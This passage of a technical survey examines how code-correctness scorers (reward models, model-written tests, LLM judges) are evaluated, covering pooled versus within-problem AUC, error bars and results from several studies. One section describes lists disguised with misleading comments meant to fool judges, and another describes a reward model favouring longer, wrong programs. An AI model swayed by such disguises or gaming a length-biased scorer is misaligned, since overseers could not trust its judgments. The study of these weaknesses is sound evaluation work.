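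The tie between X and Y also depends on the 50% pass rate. Suppose that only 5% of candidates are correct, and that X still picks out 40% of the incorrect ones and Y 40% of the correct ones. With eight candidates, X's gap is then 0.08 and Y's is 0.14, or 23% and 43% of the ceiling, compared with 52% for both at a 50% pass rate. Dividing by the ceiling therefore removes the effect of difficulty exactly at N = 2, but only partly at larger N. Any report of the gap should also give best-of-N and worst-of-N.

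### Problems with only one outcome

If every candidate for a problem passes, or every one fails, the problem adds zero to the gap whatever the scorer does. Suppose that 40 of 100 problems have both passing and failing candidates, and that a scorer's average gap on those 40 is 0.50. The average gap over all 100 problems is then 0.20. Adding another 100 problems that the model always solves would halve it to 0.10 with no change in the scorer. Sun and colleagues discard some generated tests for the same reason, because a test that every program passes or every program fails cannot move one program above another.

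Researchers studying ranking can reasonably leave these problems out if they report how many there were. Users still encounter such problems, so the gap over all problems better indicates what selection achieves in practice.

The within-problem AUC can be computed only for problems with both correct and incorrect candidates, because it compares pairs containing one of each. Studies differ in how they average it over these problems. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives each problem equal weight. *LPDS* (2026), which studies how models handle harder versions of the same question, weights each group of versions by its number of correct–incorrect pairs.

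Weighting problems equally and weighting them by their number of correct-incorrect pairs can give noticeably different averages. If A is 1.0 on a problem with one correct and nine incorrect candidates, and 0.6 on a problem with five of each, equal weights give 0.80. Weighting by pairs gives 0.71, because the first problem has 9 pairs and the second has 25. When all pools are the same size, weighting by pairs matches the two-candidate gap, because pools with a more even split more often produce a draw of one correct and one incorrect candidate.

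### Pooling scores across problems

A more serious mistake is to pool the candidates for all problems and compute one AUC. A scorer can then do well by giving higher scores to candidates for easy problems.

Suppose two problems have ten candidates each. Nine pass on the easy problem and one passes on the hard one. A scorer gives every candidate for the easy problem a 1 and every candidate for the hard problem a 0. It cannot rank the candidates for either problem, so its within-problem AUC is 0.5 and its best-worst gap is zero. But pooling the candidates gives 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect candidate. The scorer ranks 81 of them correctly, because the correct candidate comes from the easy problem and the incorrect one from the hard problem. It ties on 18 and gets one wrong. With ties counted as half, its pooled AUC is 0.90.

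Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. This share is usually tiny. With M problems of equal size and similar pass rates it is about 1/M, since each candidate has far more rivals on other problems than on its own. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which studies signs of certainty in models' reasoning, pairs from different questions made up 99.05% of the total. One such sign had an AUC of 0.583 within questions and 0.799 when pooled.

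Bulut also scored each of 192,315 math solutions by the share of *other* attempts at the same problem that succeeded, without using the solution itself. This rule reached a pooled AUC of 0.873. Within a problem, however, it ranks every incorrect attempt above every correct one, because a correct attempt has one fewer success among the others. Choosing the highest-scored solution would therefore pick an incorrect one whenever the problem had any.

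The same problem can affect trained predictors. Bulut rebuilt a published type of probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state, and used it to predict success from the first four tokens of a solution. Its pooled AUC was 0.849, but on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUC was 0.496, no better than chance.

Programs show a weaker form of this. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write ten programs per problem and tested several ways of predicting correctness from the models' output probabilities and internal states. When the predictors moved from one programming language to another, pooled AUC was 0.67 to 0.81, but within-problem AUC was only 0.58 to 0.64. At a base pass rate of 50%, the within-problem figures imply a two-candidate gap of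 0.08 to 0.14, while the pooled figures would wrongly give 0.17 to 0.31. Campos and colleagues conclude that the predictors are more useful for flagging problems that need checking than for choosing among programs.

The best-worst gap avoids this flaw as long as the researcher ranks each problem's candidates separately. Comparing the top tenth of all candidates in a benchmark with the bottom tenth would reintroduce it. Such a comparison is even more doubtful for reward models trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, because their scores need not share a scale across problems.

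### How precise a measured gap is

A pass rate or error rate measured on a few hundred problems is only a rough estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate s measured on n problems as √(s(1 − s)/n). On HumanEval's 164 problems, a top-1 error of 20% has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/164) = 0.031, or about 3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 14% to 26%.

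Programs written for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so sampling ten programs for each of 164 problems doesn't produce 1,640 independent observations. Treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to about 1 point. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing the same year found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

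The uncertainty in the gap should be calculated from the difference between the top and bottom programs' results on each problem. Suppose that the top program passes and the bottom one fails on 35% of 164 problems, the reverse happens on 5%, and the two agree on the rest. The gap is 0.30. The variance of the differences is 0.40 − 0.30² = 0.31, so the standard error is √(0.31/164) = 0.043 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39. Two scorers that rank the same pools should also be compared by subtracting their results problem by problem, which removes much of the noise from differences in problem difficulty.

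A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula:

1. Draw 164 problems at random from the 164, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep each drawn problem's whole pool together and recompute the gap.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Campos and colleagues compare their predictors by resampling whole problems 2,000 times. Miller considers this method, the bootstrap, unnecessary for plain averages, and the gap is a plain average. The bootstrap is more useful when the gap is divided by its ceiling, because the numerator and denominator both vary with the choice of problems.

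Sampling more programs per problem helps only up to a point. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 pools of scored answers and found that, with 64 answers per question, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the top choice was correct. Reducing that part requires more problems rather than more samples per problem. If a claim covers only the problems in one benchmark, the differences between them are not a source of error, and the researcher can keep the problems fixed and resample the programs within each one. A claim about new problems of the same kind requires resampling the problems.

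These intervals also assume that the researcher chose N beforehand. Someone who computes the gap for every N up to 64 and reports the largest will tend to report one that chance has inflated. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore construct bands that cover the whole best-of-N curve at once. For 100 questions and every N up to 64, a standard method needed 192,000 answers to estimate the curve to within about 3 points, and their own method needed 79,133. Most studies of code scorers would need fewer answers if they chose one or two values of N in advance.

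## Measured gaps in easy and hard pools of programs

A scorer's accuracy depends heavily on the programs it has to rank. Five programs that range from useless to correct are much easier to rank than five that differ by one small bug each. Readers therefore can't learn much from a published accuracy figure unless they know who wrote the programs and how the researchers chose among them.

### Pools that spread evenly from failing to passing

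Ficek and colleagues controlled the mix of correct and incorrect programs. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval Plus (about 764 tests per problem on average) and MBPP Plus (about 109). For each problem, they had GPT-4o write many programs from two prompts. One asked for a correct solution, and the other asked for a "somewhat incorrect" one and suggested mistakes, such as ignoring the last element of a list or mishandling negative numbers.

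They ran all the programs and recorded the share of tests each one passed. If several programs had the same share, they kept only the fastest. They also dropped programs that failed every test because of a crash or a syntax error, since such a program might be almost right. They then chose five programs per problem with shares as evenly spaced as possible, ideally 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The 100% program was always the benchmark's own reference solution. Where GPT-4o's programs did not cover the range, the researchers supplied their own, 25 in all. They named the two resulting sets HE-R+ (164 problems) and MBPP-R+ (378 problems).

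Each scorer then ranked the five programs. The table shows how often each scorer put the best program first and the worst last. Random ordering would do each 20% of the time.

| Scorer | HE-R+: best first | HE-R+: worst last | MBPP-R+: best first | MBPP-R+: worst last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 68.3% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 40.5% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 77.4% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 60.4% | 53.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
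| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | 76.2% | 59.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| Tests by Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 60.4% | 48.5% | 51.1% |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1% | 80.7% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| Tests by DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| Tests by o3-mini | 88.2% | 84.0% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

The first four rows show reward models, and the two AceCodeRM models are the AceCoder scorers of Zeng and colleagues. For the other rows, a language model wrote ten tests per problem, and each program's score was the share of those tests it passed.

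The reward models were competitive with model-written tests at finding the best program, but not at finding the worst. At finding the best, AceCodeRM-32B was 1.7 points behind the tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of the same size, on HE-R+ and 6.4 points ahead on MBPP-R+. At finding the worst, it was 27 points behind on HE-R+ and 35 points behind on MBPP-R+. AceCodeRM-32B found the best program more often than the smaller AceCodeRM-7B did, but found the worst one less often.

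Stronger models generated better tests, and for the strongest models, generating more tests also helped. When DeepSeek-R1 generated 25 tests instead of ten, it ranked the best program first on 91.6% of HE-R+ problems, but on MBPP-R+ it levelled off at about 80%. Showing a model a candidate program made its tests worse. The models tended to treat the program's behavior as correct, even when the prompt warned that the program might contain mistakes.

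### Why reward models were weaker at the bottom

Ficek and colleagues suggest that ranking incorrect programs is partly subjective, because a program can give wrong answers and still have merit. For example, if the task is to report whether a number is prime, one program might always answer "no", while another checks for primes properly but returns the opposite answer. If most of the test numbers are not prime, the first program passes most tests. The second passes none, so it gets the lowest possible rank by share of tests passed, yet a programmer could repair it by changing one word. A reward model could defensibly rate the second program above the first, but the benchmark would count that as an error.

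Generated tests have an advantage on this measure. They score a program by the share of tests it passes, which is also how the benchmark defines "worst", while reward models learn to produce a different kind of score.

AceCoder's training rule may also contribute, since it never paired two bad programs and left out programs that passed no tests. But the rule can't be the whole cause, because the two Nemotron models were not trained on AceCoder's pairs and were also much weaker at the bottom than at the top on MBPP-R+.

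Another result suggests that the pool of programs affects how well scorers rank them. The researchers built another version, HE-R, from the original HumanEval tests, fewer than ten per problem. On HE-R, the four reward models put the worst program last only 16.5% to 29.3% of the time, while random ordering would do so at least 22% of the time. They still put the best program first on 65% to 83% of problems. Ranking by tests that language models wrote identified the worst program at least 70% of the time. The problems and reward models were the same as in HE-R+, so the fall of roughly 25 to 45 points must come from the choice of programs and the coarser labels, though Ficek and colleagues don't explain it.

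Scorers' weakness at ranking the worst programs matters less than it appears to for someone who only wants a working program. If a scorer ranks a program that passes 25% of the tests below one that passes none, the benchmark counts an error, but neither program works, since only the reference solution passes every test. The best-worst gap loses points only when the scorer ranks the reference solution last.

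In the published figures, AceCodeRM-32B put the reference solution first on 77.4% of HE-R+ problems, so it can have put it last on at most the other 22.6%. Its best-worst gap is therefore between 0.55 and 0.77, out of a possible 1. The same reasoning gives a gap between 0.50 and 0.75 on MBPP-R+. When it put the wrong program last, it must usually have confused one failing program with another.

### What an even spread leaves out

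Spacing the programs evenly by test pass rate removes many of the hardest comparisons. The second-best program usually passes around three quarters of the tests, so a scorer seldom has to choose between a correct program and one that fails a single rare case. People wrote the correct reference solutions, while GPT-4o wrote nearly all the incorrect programs, often with a deliberate bug, so a scorer could gain points by recognising the style of either. HumanEval's solutions have also been public since 2021, so some scorers may have trained on them.

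In a natural pool, one model writes all the candidates, and many of them share the same approach and mistake. AceCoder's larger scorer beat random choice by 57 points on HE-R+, but it did slightly worse than greedy decoding on a natural pool of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs for the same problems. Qwen already solved most of these problems, so the scorer had little room to help, and most of the mistakes in the pool were probably subtle.

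An artificial pool can also have a smaller share of correct programs than a natural one, which makes it harder in that respect. Only one program in five is correct on HE-R+, while most natural samples for an easy problem may be correct. A figure of 77.4% on these pools is therefore not comparable with a best-of-N pass rate on the same benchmark.

### CodeScaler's separated scores

Zhu and colleagues tested their reward model, CodeScaler, on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base generated during reinforcement learning on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and incorrect ones 3.77. They report that this gap is 1.71 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 4.2 points. A correct program outscored an incorrect one 87.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.879), and the top-scored program was correct in 79.8% of groups.

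The effect size and the AUC are almost the same piece of information. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect programs follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Subtract the score of a random incorrect program from that of a random correct one. The result has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The correct program wins when the difference is above zero, so

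AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1.71 this gives Φ(1.21), or 0.887, which is within a point of the reported 0.879.

Neither figure determines how often the top choice is correct. Under the same bell curves, the top choice in a group of eight would be correct about 62% of the time with one correct program in the group, 83% with two and 96% with four. The reported 79.8% would fit groups with mostly one or two correct programs, or a scorer that ranks less well within a problem than the AUC suggests.

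That second reading is a real possibility, because pooling pairs from different problems can inflate an AUC, and the researchers don't say that the pairs came from the same problem. Mixing programs from different stages of training could inflate it further. When CodeScaler served as the training reward, the average score rose from 1.73 at the start to 8.82 after 200 steps, and more of the programs were correct. This makes it easier to rank a late program against an early one than to rank two programs from the same step.

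Among groups with both passing and failing programs, the researchers found 347 in which the top-scored program failed and 166 in which the lowest-scored program passed. If the 79.8% also refers only to these mixed groups, there were about 1,720 of them, the lowest-scored program passed in about 10%, and the gap in pass rates between the top-scored and lowest-scored programs was about 0.70. If the 79.8% includes groups in which every program passed or every program failed, the gap can't be calculated from these numbers.

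A bigger concern is that the check overlaps with CodeScaler's training data. CodeScaler was trained for three passes on pairs built from programs that the same model had written for the same collection of problems. Zhu and colleagues don't mention setting any problems aside for this check. If the checked programs came from the same run, many of them may have been in the training pairs with their correct labels. If they came from a later run, they were new programs for problems already used in training. Either way, 0.879 and 79.8% measure how well CodeScaler fits familiar problems, and its accuracy on new ones is probably lower.

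CodeScaler's results on other benchmarks are fairer evidence. On CodeContests, using CodeScaler to choose one of eight programs raised the pass rate of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct from 18.4% to 25.1% and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15.9% to 21.8%. On HumanEval-X, which poses the same problems in five programming languages, the gains for Qwen3-8B ranged from 1.2 points in JavaScript to 8.0 in Java. So CodeScaler helps on problems outside its training collection, though these figures don't show what share of the possible gain it achieved.

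Easy incorrect programs can raise an AUC a lot. Zhu and colleagues tested CodeScaler on a separate set that included programs written for other problems. CodeScaler gave these unrelated programs an average score of −14.85, far below the 3.77 for ordinary incorrect programs in the main check. Its AUC on this set was 0.990, while an otherwise similar scorer trained without unrelated programs reached 0.911. The high AUC means CodeScaler can tell whether a program addresses the right problem, which is much easier than finding a bug in one that does.

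### Programs and tests that score each other

Generated tests ordered the evenly spread pools better than reward models did, but a simple count of passes gives a wrong test as much weight as a right one. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) weights tests by how many good programs pass them. It uses the resulting ranking to build training pairs for code-writing models without relying on human-written tests.

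For each problem, a language model writes 15 programs and 15 tests, and a computer runs every program on every test. All programs and tests start with a score of 1. In each round the scores change as follows:

- new program score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (total score of the tests it passes)
- new test score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (total score of the programs that pass it)

The number d sets how fast the scores change. Zhang and colleagues use d = 0.85 and ten rounds. The idea comes from PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it.

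Their worked example has three programs and three tests, with d = 0.5. The code for it updates the tests first in each round and then uses their new scores for the programs:

| Program | Tests it passes | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 1 | 1.75 | 2.69 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs 2 and 3 each pass one test, so counting passed tests would tie them. Mutual scoring ranks program 2 higher because program 1 also passes test A, which makes that test look more reliable. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the ranking.

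Zhang and colleagues compared three such rankings with the programs' actual correctness on HumanEval. They used Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which are 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none.

| Ranking method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual scoring | 0.860 | 0.805 |
| Number of generated tests passed | 0.772 | 0.725 |
| Passes every generated test or not | 0.611 | 0.611 |

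The strictest method did worst because a single wrong test is enough to reject a correct program. The number of samples also mattered. With five programs and tests per problem, mutual scoring had a Spearman correlation of 0.743, lower than simple counting with 15. Going from 15 to 50 barely changed mutual scoring's correlation (0.861).

The counting method also served as a training baseline. For each problem, the researchers paired the program that passed the most generated tests with the one that passed the fewest, and trained a model to prefer the first. Like the best-worst gap, this uses the two ends of a ranking, but the top program may be incorrect. Training on these pairs raised DeepSeekCoder-1.3B's pass rate on HumanEval from 31.5% to 37.2%. Pairs from mutual scoring raised it to 42.1%, and randomly chosen pairs lowered it to 21.3%. Mutual scoring beat counting by eight of HumanEval's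 164 problems, which is only suggestive on its own, but the same ordering appeared on MBPP and with two other models.

The researchers also tried CodeT's scoring rule with one of those models, MagiCoder-S-DS-6.7B. Training on the resulting pairs gave 76.2% on HumanEval, compared with 78.7% for counting and 83.5% for mutual scoring. However, they used 15 samples, while CodeT normally uses about 100.

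Mutual scoring has the same weakness as CodeT: wrong programs may agree with one another. In the worked example, suppose the model had written program 3 three times instead of once, and that test C contains the same mistake. The copies and test C would then raise each other's scores. By the fourth round, each copy scores 6.02 and program 1 scores 6.01, and the gap widens after that. With enough rounds, the ranking favours the largest group of programs and tests that agree, whether or not they are right.

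### Near-misses, stronger generators and disguises

Venkatkrishna and colleagues varied the difficulty of the pool in a more controlled way. They collected 4,903 competitive-programming problems and had eight language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java. From these they made lists of two to five programs, all by the same model, with exactly one correct program in each. There were four kinds of list for testing:

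- *Easy*: the incorrect programs pass at most half the tests, and weaker models wrote all of them.
- *Stronger generators*: the incorrect programs are just as bad, but larger models wrote them, for instance Llama-3.1-70B instead of the 8B version.
- *Near-miss*: the incorrect programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests.
- *Disguised*: these are the easy lists with misleading text added. A note may claim that an incorrect program is the competition's official solution or the work of an experienced developer. The correct program may carry comments about a nonexistent error or a note that a junior developer wrote it.

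Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained their judges only on easy lists, and no problem appeared in both training and testing. List accuracy is the share of lists on which the judge picks the correct program. Lists of two, three, four and five programs are equally common, so random guessing would average 32.08%, the mean of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

| Judge | Easy | Stronger generators | Near-miss | Disguised |
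|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, short reasoning | 38.8% | 40.5% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7B, short reasoning | 57.7% | 51.8% | 38.6% | 52.2% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| 14B, short reasoning | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |

The best judge lost the most on near-misses, 21 points, compared with about four points each for stronger generators and disguises. Olmo3-7B, a judge from another model family, showed the same pattern, scoring 86.2% on easy lists and 67.7% on near-misses.

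Part of that loss has little to do with spotting bugs, because list accuracy also counts responses that don't end in a readable choice as wrong. These made up about 10% of the best judge's responses on near-miss lists, compared with 2% on easy lists. Among its readable responses, accuracy fell from 90% on easy lists to 74% on near-miss lists, a 16-point drop that is still by far the largest of the three.

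The researchers also had the judges compare every pair of programs in a list, ranked the programs by number of wins, and measured the agreement with the true order using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For the judges with long reasoning it was:

| Judge | Easy | Stronger generators | Near-miss | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
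| 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 7B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 14B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

A tau of 0.60 means about 80% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.31 means about 65%. Tau falls sharply on near-misses partly because of how the programs are labeled. The true order is again based on the share of tests passed, and with around 25 tests per problem, two near-misses may differ by a single test. A judge that always finds the correct program can still have a low tau if it can't order the incorrect ones.

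Tau also excludes unreadable responses, so a judge that often fails to answer can still score well. One 1.5B judge gave a readable choice only about 43% of the time. Its list accuracy on near-misses was 23.4%, worse than guessing, but its tau of 0.12 was the highest at that size.

### What reasoning adds

Long reasoning raised the 14B judge's accuracy by 23 to 29 points on every kind of list. The gain was largest on disguised lists, where accuracy rose from 54.2% with short reasoning to 83.7% with long reasoning. The 1.5B judge gained only 6 to 11 points, and without long reasoning it did no better than guessing on near-misses and disguised lists.

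These gains come from several changes. The short- and long-reasoning judges started from different versions of the same base model, and the long-reasoning version had already learned to write out extended reasoning. The long-reasoning judge was also allowed about 16,000 tokens in training, instead of 4,000. With the limit held at 4,000, the 14B long-reasoning judge scored 54.6% on near-misses, ten points more than the short-reasoning one. Raising the limit to 16,000 added another 12 points. The token limit therefore seems to matter about as much as the style of reasoning when a judge has to trace what several similar programs do.

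More expensive training did not improve accuracy on near-misses. The judges in the table wrote new verdicts throughout their reinforcement learning. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also trained a 14B judge on a fixed collection of good and bad verdicts, at about a fifth of the cost. It scored 67.6% on near-misses, compared with 66.8% for its counterpart in the table, but was 5 to 13 points behind on the other lists. All of these judges were trained only on easy lists. Adding near-misses to the training of the 1.5B judges hardly changed their accuracy on near-misses, but the researchers did not try this with larger judges.

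### From constructed lists to natural samples

Venkatkrishna and colleagues then tested the judges on natural pools. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Picking a program at random solved 15.6% of the problems, and coverage was 26.2%. Using the 21 judges to pick solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, depending on the judge.

Most of the gap between the best judge's 24.8% on natural pools and its 88.0% on easy lists comes from problems that no candidate solved. On the problems with at least one correct program, it chose a correct one about 95% of the time. A random choice from those pools would be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 32% on the easy lists, so by this measure they were easier than the easy lists. A stronger code-writing model, or a harder set of problems, could produce natural pools with more near-misses and fewer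 correct programs.

Scores on the constructed lists predicted which judges would do better on natural samples. Each judge's pass rate was uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the researchers compared judges on the same problems and kept the 37 comparisons with a statistically clear winner. The judge with the higher list accuracy won 35 of these, and the judge with the higher Kendall's tau won all 37. The judge with the higher score on the benchmark of Paul and colleagues, which tests choosing the better of two programs, won 29. That benchmark also covers code from outside programming contests and qualities other than correctness, so it is a less direct test of choosing a working solution to a contest problem.

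## How often the top-scored program fails the tests

Top-1 error is the share of problems on which the highest-scored program fails the tests. It is the main measure for someone who samples many programs but runs only that one. It includes problems where no candidate passes, so any choice would fail, and problems where the scorer ranks a failing candidate above every passing one.

### Separating weak pools from wrong choices

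*Selection error* leaves out the problems on which no candidate passes. It is the share of the remaining problems on which the top-scored candidate fails:

selection error = 1 − best-of-N / coverage.

Top-1 error then has two parts:

top-1 error = (1 − coverage) + coverage × selection error.

Suppose a model writes at least one passing program for 40 of 100 problems, and the scorer picks a passing one for 30 of them. Top-1 error, measured over all 100 problems, is 70%. Selection error, measured over the 40 problems with a passing program, is 25%. If a stronger model writes a passing program for 80 problems and the same scorer picks one for 60, top-1 error drops to 40% because the new model solves more problems, while selection error stays at 25%.

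Papers often report coverage as the result of an "oracle", an imaginary selector that finds a passing candidate whenever one exists. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this result measures the pool of candidates, and that an oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the hidden test results. In the paper's software repair experiments, a model wrote eight patches per task, and every selection method chose from the same eight. Coverage was therefore identical for all the methods, and any difference in their results came from how they chose.

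### Four benchmarks, two error rates

Orlanski and colleagues report enough figures to calculate both error rates on four benchmarks. They sampled 128 programs per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct at a temperature of 1.0. They trained reward models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on problems from CodeContests and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that Qwen answers by writing a short program. They did not train on HumanEval or MBPP, so the results on those benchmarks show how well the reward models score programs for less familiar problems. They trained each reward model six times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

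The table gives best-of-64 results for the larger scorer. Selecting with the full tests finds a passing program whenever the 64 candidates include one, so the result equals coverage.

| Benchmark | Scorer's choice passes | Coverage | Top-1 error | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 6.34% | 20.69% | 93.7% | 69.4% |
| MBPP | 69.70% | 90.04% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| HumanEval | 81.37% | 95.97% | 18.6% | 15.2% |
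| GSM8K | 87.05% | 97.96% | 13.0% | 11.1% |

On CodeContests, the top-scored program fails on about 94% of the 165 problems, including the 79% where all 64 candidates fail. About 34 problems have a passing candidate, and the scorer ranks one first on about 10 of them. The scorer therefore does poorly even when a passing candidate is available, choosing a failing program on more than two thirds of those problems.

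Across six training runs with different seeds, the scorer's result on CodeContests had a standard deviation of 0.69 points. That figure doesn't include uncertainty due to the choice of benchmark problems. With only 34 covered problems, this alone could easily put the selection error off by 8 points in either direction.

As the code-writing model got larger, top-1 error fell more steadily than selection error. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, coverage on CodeContests was 2.16% and the scorer's top-1 error was 99.4%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, coverage was 31.98% and top-1 error was 87.1%. Across all five code-writing models, selection error varied between 60% and 72% with no steady trend, and most of that variation could be noise. The lower top-1 error therefore doesn't show that the scorer judged the larger models' programs much better.

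### What a random choice would have achieved

Selection error depends on how many of the candidates are correct, so a low error may reflect a high share of correct candidates more than a good scorer. On HumanEval, the 128 samples for a problem contained 101 distinct programs on average, and 78 of those passed. A random pick would therefore be right about three quarters of the time, which is not far below the scorer's 81.37%.

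The scorer is harder to compare with a random choice on CodeContests. About 93% of the programs fail one of the first ten tests, so at most about 7% can be correct. A random pick would do about as well as the scorer's 6.34% if nearly all the remaining programs were correct, but much worse if few were. The paper lists the number of correct programs per problem, but the CodeContests entries can't all be right. It gives an average of 0.10 for the 14B generator, although the full tests found a correct program on 32% of the problems, which requires an average of at least 0.32.

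Majority voting is a stronger baseline than random choice. Here it chooses the program whose text, after automatic formatting, appears most often in the pool. On HumanEval it was right 84.21% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the larger scorer and 4.9 more than the smaller one. It works there because the solutions are short and correct ones are often identical. On CodeContests, nearly all of the 128 programs differ in some detail, so voting was right on only 2.55% of problems.

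Orlanski and colleagues report that their reward models are on average 32.86% more accurate than majority voting. That figure is relative, and the larger scorer led by less than 4 percentage points on every benchmark. In relative terms, the larger scorer was about 5% better on GSM8K and MBPP and 3% worse on HumanEval. Most of the average gain comes from CodeContests, where the larger scorer's 6.34% was two and a half times majority voting's 2.55%.

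The sampling temperature also matters, and the best setting depends on who does the choosing. These are the larger scorer's results on HumanEval:

| Temperature | Coverage | Scorer's choice passes | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.46% | 86.44% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 94.05% | 84.78% | 9.9% |
| 1.0 | 95.97% | 81.37% | 15.2% |

A higher temperature makes the pool more likely to contain a correct program, but it also adds more wrong ones that the scorer may rate as correct. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 improves the result by 4.5 points when complete tests select the program, but lowers it by 5 points when this scorer does. The scorer's result also fell on MBPP, from 73.93% to 69.70%. On CodeContests it stayed between 5% and 8% at every temperature, with no clear trend.

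### Wrong programs that score well

Orlanski and colleagues collected programs that the scorer ranked in the top 16 of 128 but that failed the first test, to see what the scorer was missing. They argue that many contain errors that hardly change how the code looks. For example, in Python, 7 / 2 is 3.5 and 7 // 2 is 3, so a program that uses / to compute a position in a list will crash. Writing int(x / y) avoids the crash but can still differ from x // y for negative numbers, since int(−3 / 2) is −1 and −3 // 2 is −2.

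Another pattern is removing items from a list while looping over it. The code looks correct, but a single test is enough to reveal the bug. A loop that tries to delete the even numbers from [2, 4, 5] this way leaves [4, 5], because 4 moves into 2's place when 2 is removed and the loop skips it.

The paper then makes a much stronger claim, that three patterns are 22 to 46 times more common in these overrated programs than in correct ones. Its own table of frequencies on CodeContests looks far less dramatic. The table covers problems with at least one correct program, and the last column here is the ratio of the two before it:

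| Pattern | All programs | Top 16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorted() without a key | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| / instead of // | 2.9% | 3.4% | 1.2 |
| .remove() in a loop | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.6 |
| Arithmetic on large numbers | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| while len(...) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.1 |

No ratio in the table reaches 2, which is hard to reconcile with the claimed ratio of 46 for the `while len(...)` pattern. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the table compares the top 16 with the whole pool, while the claim compares failing programs in the top 16 with correct programs. But if about 0.8% of those failing programs contain the pattern, a ratio of 46 means that only about one correct program in 5,800 does. The 7B model wrote about 21,000 programs for CodeContests, of which at most 1,400 or so were correct, so that rate amounts to less than one program. Unless the researchers pooled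 many more programs than this, the ratio can't be a stable measurement.

Some of the patterns are not errors. When `x` is a list, `while len(x) > 0` does the same as `while x`. Python's integers have no maximum size, so multiplying three large numbers before taking a remainder gives the right answer, although the paper describes this as an overflow. The example of removal during a loop iterates over a range of numbers and removes items from a separate set, which is harmless in itself. That program more likely fails because it tries to remove an item it has just found to be missing.

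The table does support the weaker claim that these patterns have little effect on the scorer's rankings in either direction. They also can't explain most of the scorer's mistakes, because the five patterns added together appear in less than 10% of the top 16.

Zhu and colleagues looked for a different bias in CodeScaler by comparing cases where its top choice failed with cases where its top choice passed. The failing programs were 28% longer, contained 37% more keywords associated with algorithms, and came with reasoning that was 38% longer. Among programs that CodeScaler ranked last, correct ones came with responses about half as long as those of incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that CodeScaler's scores partly reflect length rather than quality.

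Failing top choices could be longer on average even if length had no effect on the score, because hard problems tend to need longer programs and are also where a scorer's top choice is most likely to fail. Comparing each failing top choice with a correct program for the same problem would control for difficulty.

One example compares two programs for the same problem, which is to count the swaps between neighbouring balls needed to move all the black balls to the right-hand end of a row. A short correct program scored 3.97. A program more than twice as long, with a comment on nearly every step, scored 7.53 even though it moves the black balls to the left instead. For one white ball followed by one black ball, the longer program returns 1, but the correct answer is 0.

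### Running a few tests before scoring

If wrong programs near the top cause the errors, removing some of them before scoring should help. Orlanski and colleagues tried several filters without changing the scorer, so a filter could improve the result only by deleting failing programs that would otherwise have come first.

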